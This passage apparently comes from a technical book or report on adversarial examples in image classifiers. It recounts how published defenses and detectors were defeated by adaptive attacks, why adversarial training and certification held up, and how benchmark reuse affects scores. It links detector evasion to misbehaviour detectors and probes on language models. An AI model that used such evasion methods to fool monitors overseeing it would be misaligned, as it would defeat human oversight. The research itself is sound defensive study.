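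The attacker can avoid the loop by a change of variable. Some of these defenses replace the input with the most similar image that a *generator*, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, can make from a short list of numbers, *z*. The attacker changes *z* rather than the image itself, then submits the image that the generator makes from the new *z*. A perfect defense would return this image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. The attacker therefore only has to calculate the gradient through the generator once.

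### Thermometer encoding

The clearest of the nine cases is a defense that came with unusually high numbers. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, tried to stop small changes from adding up. They replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With *l* levels, entry *k* in the row is

1 if *x* > *k*/*l*, and 0 otherwise.

With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 passes the first six thresholds and becomes 1111110000. It keeps that code between about 0.63 and 0.69, so small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. But a value of 0.68 can move to 0.711 within the usual bound, which turns the seventh entry into a 1. If brightness values were spread evenly, more than half would be close enough to a threshold to cross it. The attacker can therefore still make many useful changes, but can't use the gradient to find them.

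Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient attacks could not work on these codes, so they designed their own attack. They used it for *adversarial training* (training a classifier on adversarial examples until it gets them right) and then for testing. On CIFAR-10, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against this attack. With adversarial training, accuracy rose to 79.16%, which Athalye and colleagues round to 80%. The previous best result was 50%.

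Buckman and colleagues had also tried a *transferred* attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for one classifier and uses them on another. They made theirs for an ordinary adversarially trained classifier without the encoding, and these examples lowered the accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows everything about a defense can use the transferred examples too, so the accuracy against such an attacker could not be higher than 67%. Their own results therefore indicated that the 80% came from a weak attack.

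For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry in the row with

min(max(*x* − *k*/*l*, 0), 1).

At a brightness of 0.66, the stand-in produces 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the real code. (The paper says to round down, but that would turn every entry into zero and must be a slip.) The first six entries change smoothly with the brightness, unlike those of the real code, so the attacker has a gradient to follow.

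The new attack reduced the accuracy of the encoding alone from 50% to 0%. The encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had added about 30 points to the published accuracy while apparently making the classifier easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the comparatively weak attack used in training, which never exposed the classifier to anything like theirs.

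### What was left of the nine

The table gives the accuracy under attack that each defense's designers reported and the accuracy that remained after Athalye and colleagues attacked it. A dash means there is no comparable claim.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Reported accuracy | Accuracy left in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (flags images by their distance from others) | Shattered | – | 5% |
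| Input transformations (such as compressing or patching the image) | Shattered, some also random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random parts of the network) | Random | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image toward a more probable one) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with a generator's closest match) | Vanishing | 96% | 55% |
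| Adversarial training | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 16% | 15% |

The defenses' scores can't be compared directly, because their designers used different image collections and different limits on how much an attacker could change an image. Defense-GAN's 96%, for example, was measured on handwritten digits, which are much easier to protect than photographs.

Thermometer encoding counts as "completely" broken, even though 30% of the images in the first row survived, because it no longer added any measurable protection. The same is true of PixelDefend, which gave no extra protection when Athalye and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Against random resizing, they set themselves a harder task than the bound required. They counted an image as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, and they aimed for a particular wrong answer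 chosen at random. The attack succeeded on every image.

The second row is a detector. Its designers had noticed that adversarial examples from existing attacks tend to have a high *local intrinsic dimensionality*, a number calculated from an image's distances to its nearest neighbors. The designers did not propose it as a defense, but they argued that it was hard to evade because their own attack designed to lower the number had failed every time. Athalye and colleagues found that the gradient used in that attack was misleading, because an image's nearest neighbors change as the image is altered. They evaded the detector without correcting the gradient. They made adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, ignoring the detector entirely, and it passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The detector had apparently learned to recognize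 the products of particular attacks.

Defense-GAN was the one defense that Athalye and colleagues defeated only partly. Their change of variable worked on an idealized version that always found the generator's closest match. The real defense searched imperfectly, which altered the adversarial images enough to make them fail. A second attack, which used an approximation of the defense on the backward pass, succeeded on 45% of images. An attack in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) combined a search over the generator's inputs with averaging over random draws, and cut accuracy from 55% to 3% under the same bound.

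One of the zeros in the table, for stochastic activation pruning, came from testing an incorrect version of the defense. The defense is supposed to run each image through the network many times and average the answers, but Carlini left out the averaging when he rebuilt it for the 2018 tests. To keep the classifier accurate on ordinary images, he then had to switch off fewer parts of the network than the designers had recommended, which weakened the defense. Guneet Dhillon, one of the designers, and Carlini reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that the original attack did not work on the correct version.

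Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of obfuscated gradients. Their direct attack, which tried to force a particular wrong answer, succeeded less than half the time even after 10,000 steps, while adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier succeeded against the defended one 70% of the time. They therefore took gradients from the undefended classifier while checking the results on the defended one, which reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion that this defense fails was right, although the original evidence for it was wrong. They wrote that nobody would have found the error if both teams had not released their code.

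Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, reached the same conclusions as Athalye and colleagues. They were finishing their own retests at the same time and used mostly different attacks. One of these attacks needs no gradient. The attacker nudges every number in the image randomly up or down, nudges them all the opposite way, and compares the two losses. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the slope.

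This attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10% in Uesato and colleagues' version of the test, and reduced the accuracy of image compression, one of the input transformations, from 15% to 0%. They also reduced the accuracy of random resizing from 36% to about 1% by averaging over random draws. This agreement between teams makes it much less likely that the results depend on one team's mistakes, although Uesato's team did not test the pruning defense that Carlini had rebuilt incorrectly.

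Uesato and colleagues also ran two tests that bear on secrecy. The first was of a defense that cleaned up images before classification, which had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defense they faced. In their replication, it kept 75% accuracy against transferred examples, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked the cleaning step and the classifier together as a single network. The second was of a detector that flagged images to which a generative model assigned low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples with a false positive rate of 1%. When they optimized the examples to get a high probability from the generative model as well as to fool the classifier, the detector caught none at the same false positive rate.

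### Why adversarial training held

Adversarial training was one of two methods whose claims survived. Mądry and colleagues described it as a contest between an attacker, who chooses a change δ to each image, and a designer, who chooses the weights θ:

minimize over θ the average of [the maximum over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)],

where *y* is the correct label and no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The inner part is an attack. The outer part is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. If the loss is small even for the worst change, no attack within the bound can succeed.

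A computer can't find the exact worst change, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. To test the approximation, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses were very similar, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. As they acknowledged, a much worse change could still exist somewhere that gradients don't lead to.

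Uesato and colleagues found some further evidence that adversarial training had not spoiled a classifier's gradients. If it had, an attack that did not use gradients should have done better than one that did. Their gradient-free attack left the classifier with 51% accuracy, slightly more than the 47% left by projected gradient descent. Only 0.2% of images fooled the classifier under the gradient-free attack but not under projected gradient descent.

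Adversarial training can go wrong in the same way when the attack is too weak. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues studied classifiers trained against single-step attacks. Such training can reduce the loss in two ways. It can make the classifier robust, or it can make the loss curve so sharply around each image that a single step produces a poor attack. They found the second outcome in classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

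One of these classifiers misclassified 26.6% of the images when the attacker used that classifier's own gradients, and 36.3% when the attacker used examples made from a separate, undefended classifier. The examples made with its gradients were also weak against other classifiers. An undefended network misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the examples made from an ordinary classifier of the same type as the first. Training had weakened the attack itself, so Tramèr and colleagues compared the result to reward hacking, in that the classifier met the formal objective without doing what the researchers wanted.

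They call the effect *gradient masking*. Athalye and colleagues use that term for any defense without useful gradients, and reserve "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design causes the problem. To prevent masking that a classifier learns in training, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples made on other, fixed classifiers to the training data. The classifier being trained could not weaken these examples because they did not depend on its weights. The resulting classifiers resisted transferred attacks much better, though Tramèr and colleagues did not claim the same for attackers with full access to the classifier.

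Cascade adversarial training was the other defense whose claim held up, because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack. They had reported only 16% accuracy at about half the usual bound, where ordinary adversarial training kept over 70%.

Even the more successful version left more than half of the CIFAR-10 images open to attack. It also gives only limited protection against changes allowed under a different kind of bound, and researchers had found it hard to use on ImageNet. Others would test it for years, but in 2018 it was the only one of the nine defenses that made a substantial claim and had evidence that held up when retested.

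### Five warning signs

Nobody can calculate a large network's true robustness directly, so Athalye and colleagues looked for results that shouldn't occur if an attack is working properly. They listed five:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps. Extra steps should help, so the longer attack is probably getting stuck.
- An attacker without access to the classifier's weights does better than one with full access. The second attacker could always ignore the extra information and copy the first.
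- An attack fails on some images even with no bound on the change. Without a bound, the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so every attack should succeed.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random changes are very inefficient. In the invented classifier with 3,072 numbers, the best of 100,000 random tries would typically move the score by about 0.7, while following the gradient moves it by 9.5.
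- A larger bound doesn't lead to more successes. Every change that fits within 0.031 also fits within 0.062, so a wider search should find at least as many adversarial examples, and usually many more.

In each case, an attacker with an advantage does no better than one without it. The comparison shows that the reported accuracy is too high or, at the least, that someone should improve the attack before trusting the result, but it doesn't measure how robust the classifier is.

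Several designers had published such results without drawing this conclusion. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because the transferred attack did better than the direct one. Defense-GAN showed the third, because its designers' attack had no bound on how much it could change an image, yet fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of images and the strongest version on under 5%. The attack that failed against the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had no bound either. Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks on adversarial training, and none suggested a problem.

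A defense that shows none of the five signs may still not work. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, and a later checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), calls its own items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

### An attack as the final exam

Athalye and colleagues recommended that designers finish with an *adaptive attack*, one built after the defense is fully specified and using knowledge of how it works. They compared this to evaluating a model on test data. Test data stop being a held-out measure if developers adjust the model after seeing the result and then retest it on the same examples.

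When designers attack a defense, repair the weakness and repeat the old attack, the repaired defense will probably do well because they repaired it with that attack in mind. A fair test needs a new attack designed for the repaired version. Buckman and colleagues made this mistake more severely. They trained their best classifier on the same attack they used to test it, much as the Texarkana contractors taught children the questions on the final test.

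The comparison is limited because a test set can stay the same for every model, but someone has to invent a suitable attack for each defense, and the result depends on that person's skill and effort. A designer who hopes to publish a defense has little reason to try hard to break it. The designers of PixelDefend, for instance, dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and computationally demanding. An outside attacker wants the attack to succeed and may be too quick to accept that it has, as Carlini's error with the pruning defense suggests.

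Athalye and colleagues also recommended measuring a classifier's accuracy against the most successful attack for each image, rather than against a single attack for all images. Suppose that two attacks each fool a classifier on 50 of 100 images, but on different ones. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% when the more successful attack is used for each image. They also objected to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. They wrote that a defense has not made the classifier any more robust if it only increases the time needed to make an adversarial example from one second to ten.

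## Adversarial defenses after 2018: what still failed and what held

One of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues retested in 2018 flagged adversarial images instead of trying to classify them correctly, which makes it the closest of the nine to a misbehavior detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers and found a way to evade all of them.

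### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner varied how much the attacker knew. The least informed attacker did not know there was a detector and only tried to fool the classifier. The next knew how the designers had trained the detector but had no access to the detector itself. The best informed knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

Three of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, and two of these worked on the image itself. On handwritten digits, those two caught at least 98% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner then used gradient descent to search for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. This succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than those that fooled the classifier alone.

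The other network took its input from the classifier's inner layers, much like a probe on a language model. It detected 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, also not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. An attacker who knew the detector's weights evaded it completely, with changes still invisible. An attacker without the weights could train a substitute detector on different data and attack that instead. Of the resulting images, 84% also evaded the real detector, and a little more distortion raised this to 98%.

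Another detector used a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images of digits. Any image can be broken down into a set of standard patterns, and the adversarial digits contained far more of certain patterns that ordinary digits hardly used. Carlini and Wagner found that this difference was a side effect of the usual attacks. Each digit sits in the middle of a frame whose outer pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks changed those pixels slightly. The detector failed once the attacker left the rare patterns alone, and on photographs there was no difference to detect.

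The most resistant of the ten detectors ran each image through the classifier many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged images whose classification varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then looked for images that many random versions of the network misclassified in the same way, and 98% of these evaded the detector. On photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large as before, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one they had not completely broken.

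### Thirteen defenses whose designers had tried harder

Over the next three years, designers largely accepted that they should attack their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of designers who tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, and defeated all of them, at least partly, with well-known techniques. Most of the defenses added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied, and all twelve accepted the results.

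The designers' attacks had failed for ordinary reasons. One defense combined a classifier with a separate detector for each category, and accepted an image only if the detector for the classifier's answer agreed. To pass off a cat as a dog, an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the dog detector. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong detector was highest, which might be the truck detector even if the classifier's answer was "dog". Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong category at a time and pushed the classifier and the matching detector toward it together. This cut accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

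They had expected this defense to survive because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The number an attack tries to increase is itself a measure, and here a higher number did not reliably mean a more successful attack.

Another defense blended each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Accuracy was 63.4% against an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack. The small difference was suspicious because knowing about a defense should help the attacker a great deal. The designers had run an ineffective attack several times and averaged the resulting images, which mostly produced another ineffective image. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their attack. Accuracy dropped to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same classifier achieved without the defense.

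A third team misread its own results. Its defense, which combined the answers of several networks, still had nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The team noted that accuracy fell as the allowed change grew and took this as evidence of genuine robustness. The attack had been failing because two mathematical operations in the team's code, which should have canceled out, made the gradients unstable. Removing them and making a few other improvements to the attack cut accuracy at the usual limit of 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%.

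Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this work. They argue that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding a classifier's final scores very finely would stop a standard gradient attack but leave the classifier as easy to fool as before. An attacker could get around the rounding by comparing the scores of nearby images, but a designer could add noise to make those comparisons unreliable. Designers can also block an attack by accident, as the team with the unstable gradients did. A fixed set of attacks is therefore a useful first check, but someone still has to study each new defense and look for its weakest part.

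### Warning signs as a pass mark

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and said the list might be incomplete, but designers began to use it as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers as examples in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Some designers relied on fewer signs. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that obfuscation is hard to recognize, but described the typical test as just one of the signs, a comparison between attackers with and without access to the classifier's weights.

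Popovic and colleagues looked for a defense that obfuscated its gradients without showing any of the five signs. They chose parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had checked for the signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues added the noise to adversarially trained classifiers for 100 categories of ImageNet photographs. In one version, the noise raised accuracy under a standard many-step attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 versions they tried, which used two types of network and two bounds.

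This single counterexample shows that a defense can pass the five checks and still have obfuscated gradients, but not how often this happens. Popovic and colleagues relied on the original designers' report that the defense passed. They recommended adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, and warned that the longer list might also miss some cases.

### What adversarial training achieved

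Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from the most harmful changes that an attack can find, has held up. Researchers now track its progress on RobustBench, a public ranking that scores defended classifiers with a package of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool. Three of its attacks follow gradients in different ways, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the package's popularity to this variety, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that an attack has run long enough. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, AutoAttack's creators tested it on more than 50 published defenses and found that the reported accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points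 too high.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual bound.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Leading adversarially trained classifier (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
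| The leading classifier with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| *k*-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.3% | 18.5% | 7.4% |

Mądry and colleagues first reported that their classifier was 46% accurate under attack, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by only about two points. Later versions have done much better, partly because they used larger networks and more training images. The leading classifier used 300 million synthetic images.

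The last two rows show why AutoAttack alone is not enough. MeanSparse adds a step that filters out small variations inside the network. It seemed to improve the leading classifier's accuracy by 1.6 points, but an attack that approximated the filter on the backward pass reduced accuracy to slightly below that of the classifier without the filter. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.8% to 42.3%, compared with 42.7% without the filter. RobustBench's ranking uses the lower figure in each case and has a column that marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable.

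The *k*-winners-take-all defense, one of the thirteen in the 2020 study, was designed to destroy the gradients. A longer run of AutoAttack's random search found many adversarial examples that the standard run had missed. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack was even more effective, cutting the accuracy of another version of the defense from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench, none published after 2024, with undefended ones. For 41 CIFAR-10 classifiers, he found results for an undefended network of exactly the same design. The defended versions were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points, with a perturbation bound half as large. Bunzel also names the MeanSparse version as the most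 robust CIFAR-10 classifier, citing its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, although RobustBench ranks it second because of the tailored attack.

Adversarial training also takes longer, because every weight update requires a new attack on the classifier. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in the training, a more basic limitation that was already known in 2018. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When each classifier was scored by its worst result, accuracy was below that of random guessing. Progress on small photographs has not solved the problem elsewhere. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used decade-old techniques to make leading chatbots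 misidentify what was in a picture.

### Certificates

A *certified defense* comes with a mathematical proof that the classifier's answer for a particular image will stay the same under every change within a bound. The proof is simple for a classifier that multiplies each number in the image by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results. No change within ε can move the score by more than

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …).

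For an image with 3,072 numbers, weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and a bound of 0.031, the score can change by at most about 9.5. If the score is 12 points above the cutoff, no attack within the bound can change the answer, but there is no certificate if it is only 5 points above.

A real network has many layers, so the computer calculates a range of possible values at each layer and carries it forward to the next. These ranges tend to become wider than necessary, so the calculation may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the classifier's true robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

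One certified classifier on RobustBench is provably robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images. Its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so even a perfect attack could lower that figure by only 0.4 points. The leading adversarially trained classifier has a measured accuracy of 73.7% under attack, but nobody has proved a comparable minimum for it, so a better attack could still reduce its accuracy.

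The certified classifier gives up much of its accuracy for this certainty, getting only 44.7% of ordinary images right. Its certificate doesn't cover changes larger than the stated bound or guarantee that the original answer was correct.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that flagging a suspicious image is not much easier than classifying it correctly. Many researchers had turned to detectors because flagging seemed easier. He calls a detector robust on an image if it accepts and correctly classifies the original, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance ε. Anyone with such a detector can use it to build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust up to a distance of ε/2.

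Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance of 8, and an attacker moves a picture of a cat by 4. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the new classifier uses its answer, which must be "cat". If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4 of the altered picture for one the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original picture is within that distance. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector's answer for it must also be "cat".

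The argument also works in reverse. A classifier robust to changes of up to 4 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of up to 8, although the detector may reject more ordinary images. Being able to reject inputs therefore lets a designer cover changes about twice as large, but no larger.

Tramèr used the proof to check the claims for 14 published detectors. The results reported for one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. If that were true, someone could build a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier well beyond the best anyone had built, though none of the designers had mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

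The search through nearby images in the proof would take far too long in practice, so a good detector might exist even if no practical classifier is equally robust. Tramèr doubts that this explains the detectors' results, because computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images but falls short on new ones, apparently for lack of data. Certified defenses also fit his result closely. The best certified classifier he cites had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

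A detector that passes this check may still fail. One of the other two detectors had a claimed accuracy of about 66% at 8/255, which was plausible because it was below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at half that distance. But Tramèr and colleagues had already tested that detector in 2020, and their final attack always fooled the classifier and was never detected.

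## Benchmarks that stayed informative after years of reuse

Much of the research on adversarial defenses used CIFAR-10, whose test images researchers had been reusing since 2009. ImageNet, released the same year, had a similar history. For almost a decade, people who designed image classifiers tried ideas and kept those that raised accuracy on the public test images. Campbell's law suggests that this practice should have made the scores much less informative.

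### New images for old tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets, following the original methods as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers labeled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed.

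Every classifier did worse on the new images, by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 14 on ImageNet. But their ranking hardly changed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
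| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If reuse had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the best classifiers generally lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the results lie close to the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

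so each point gained on the old images brought about 1.7 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, each point brought about 1.1. The steep CIFAR-10 line is partly a ceiling effect, since classifiers close to 100% on the old images had little room left to differ there. Still, the progress was real.

Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = overfitting to the old images + difference in difficulty + chance.

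*Overfitting* here means score inflation from fitting a model to the particular images in the test. Chance could explain only about one point of the gap on ImageNet. The researchers mainly suspected a difference in difficulty, and they showed how easily one could arise. They recorded the share of online workers who picked each photograph as an example of its category. The version in the table matched the original test's shares as closely as possible. When they used the photographs with the highest shares instead, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test.

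This shows only that difficulty could explain the drop. By the workers' choices, the matched version should have been slightly easier than the original (an average share of 73%, against 71%), but accuracy on it was 12 points lower. Recht and colleagues could not say what made its images harder. They also could not rule out that reuse had inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Lorence's defense of the Texas school test had the same limit.

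### How reuse can spoil a test set

Statistical theory allowed for a much worse result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many questions an analyst can put to one set of data when each question may depend on the earlier answers. For *k* models tested on *n* examples, leaving out constant factors, the largest error in any score grows like

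√(log *k* / *n*) if the researchers fix all the models in advance, and

√(*k* / *n*) in the worst case if they choose models after seeing earlier scores.

A hypothetical test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with answers set by coin flips, shows where the second formula comes from. Nobody can truly do better than 50% on this test, but a contestant who submits random answer sheets and learns each score can pick the one that did slightly better than the rest by luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a more effective strategy, in which the contestant keeps every sheet that scored above 50% and answers each question with the majority vote of those sheets. A typical kept sheet is right on only about 50.4% of the questions, but voting combines these small advantages.

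| Random sheets handed in | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the sheets above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71% |

All of these would score about 50% on new questions. Submitting ten times as many sheets barely raises the best single score but roughly triples the vote's advantage, which matches its expected growth in proportion to √*k*.

An analyst can overfit to a test set without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels from 10,000 random variables. The analyst picked 500 variables that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and a separate test set, combined them into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same test set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy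 was 50%, because the analyst had also used the test set to choose the variables.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Dwork and colleagues thought Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, already provided clear evidence of such damage. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts without telling contestants which examples are in which. During the competition, contestants can submit many models and see their scores on the public part. Scores on the private part stay secret until the end and decide the winner.

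*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits the examples at random, so the two parts should be equally difficult, which avoids the main weakness of the new ImageNet test.

The competitions showed little overfitting. In the 34 scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was usually within two points, and public scores were higher about as often as private ones. Five competitions had larger gaps, but all five had very small test sets or a nonrandom split. One of them used brain recordings from only seven people.

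The best submissions showed somewhat more overfitting, as we would expect if their designers had paid the most attention to the public score. In one insurance competition with over 24,000 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. In many competitions, a stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, but most were too small to matter. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum size for a test set.

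Individual contestants can still overfit to the public score. In a competition on detecting the Higgs boson, a team led by the physicist Luboš Motl was first on the public ranking and eighth on the final one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its model semi-automatically to raise the public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, plots the competitions with the widest gaps between public and private scores. Because the plot includes only extreme cases, it doesn't contradict the finding that such gaps are uncommon.

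### Why the damage was small

One explanation is that researchers learned very little from each test. An exact score on 10,000 images can take 10,001 values, which is about 13 *bits* of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). But a researcher who only wants to know whether a new model clearly beats the previous best uses about one bit. After 20 such answers, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so a researcher with a fixed way of responding to them could have arrived at no more than about a million different models. The formula for models fixed in advance then applies to all of them at once:

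√(log 1,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.037, or about 4 points.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that a model with a *b*-bit description is unlikely to overfit a test set of *n* examples by more than a constant times √(*b*/*n*).

Blum and Hardt turned this idea into a rule for competitions. Their program gives a contestant a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. They pointed out that researchers who care only about clear improvements unknowingly follow much the same rule.

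Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a different safeguard. When a model's accuracy on the training data is close to its accuracy on the test set, their program returns only the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with random noise added. In their simulation, this prevented the false 63% accuracy.

Researchers also tended to test models that resembled one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, one is less likely to outscore the other by chance. With 50,000 images, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% probability that the scores of about 257,000 models will all be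 within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number of models about fourfold. This calculation assumes the models were fixed in advance, though, so it explains only part of the result.

Having many categories may also help a benchmark stay informative. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so scoring random guesses reveals much less about the test labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) analyzes this effect for an analyst who knows nothing about the correct labels. In practice, researchers start with a good classifier, which narrows down the likely labels and weakens the protection.

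Perhaps the simplest explanation is that nobody ran gradient descent on the test images. Researchers trained the classifiers on separate images and used the test score only to choose among finished models and training settings, as developers can also do with a misbehavior detector. The score was one number for the whole test set, whereas a gradient would have shown how to change every weight to get particular test images right.

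These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes. Recht and colleagues found little in their results to favor one over another.

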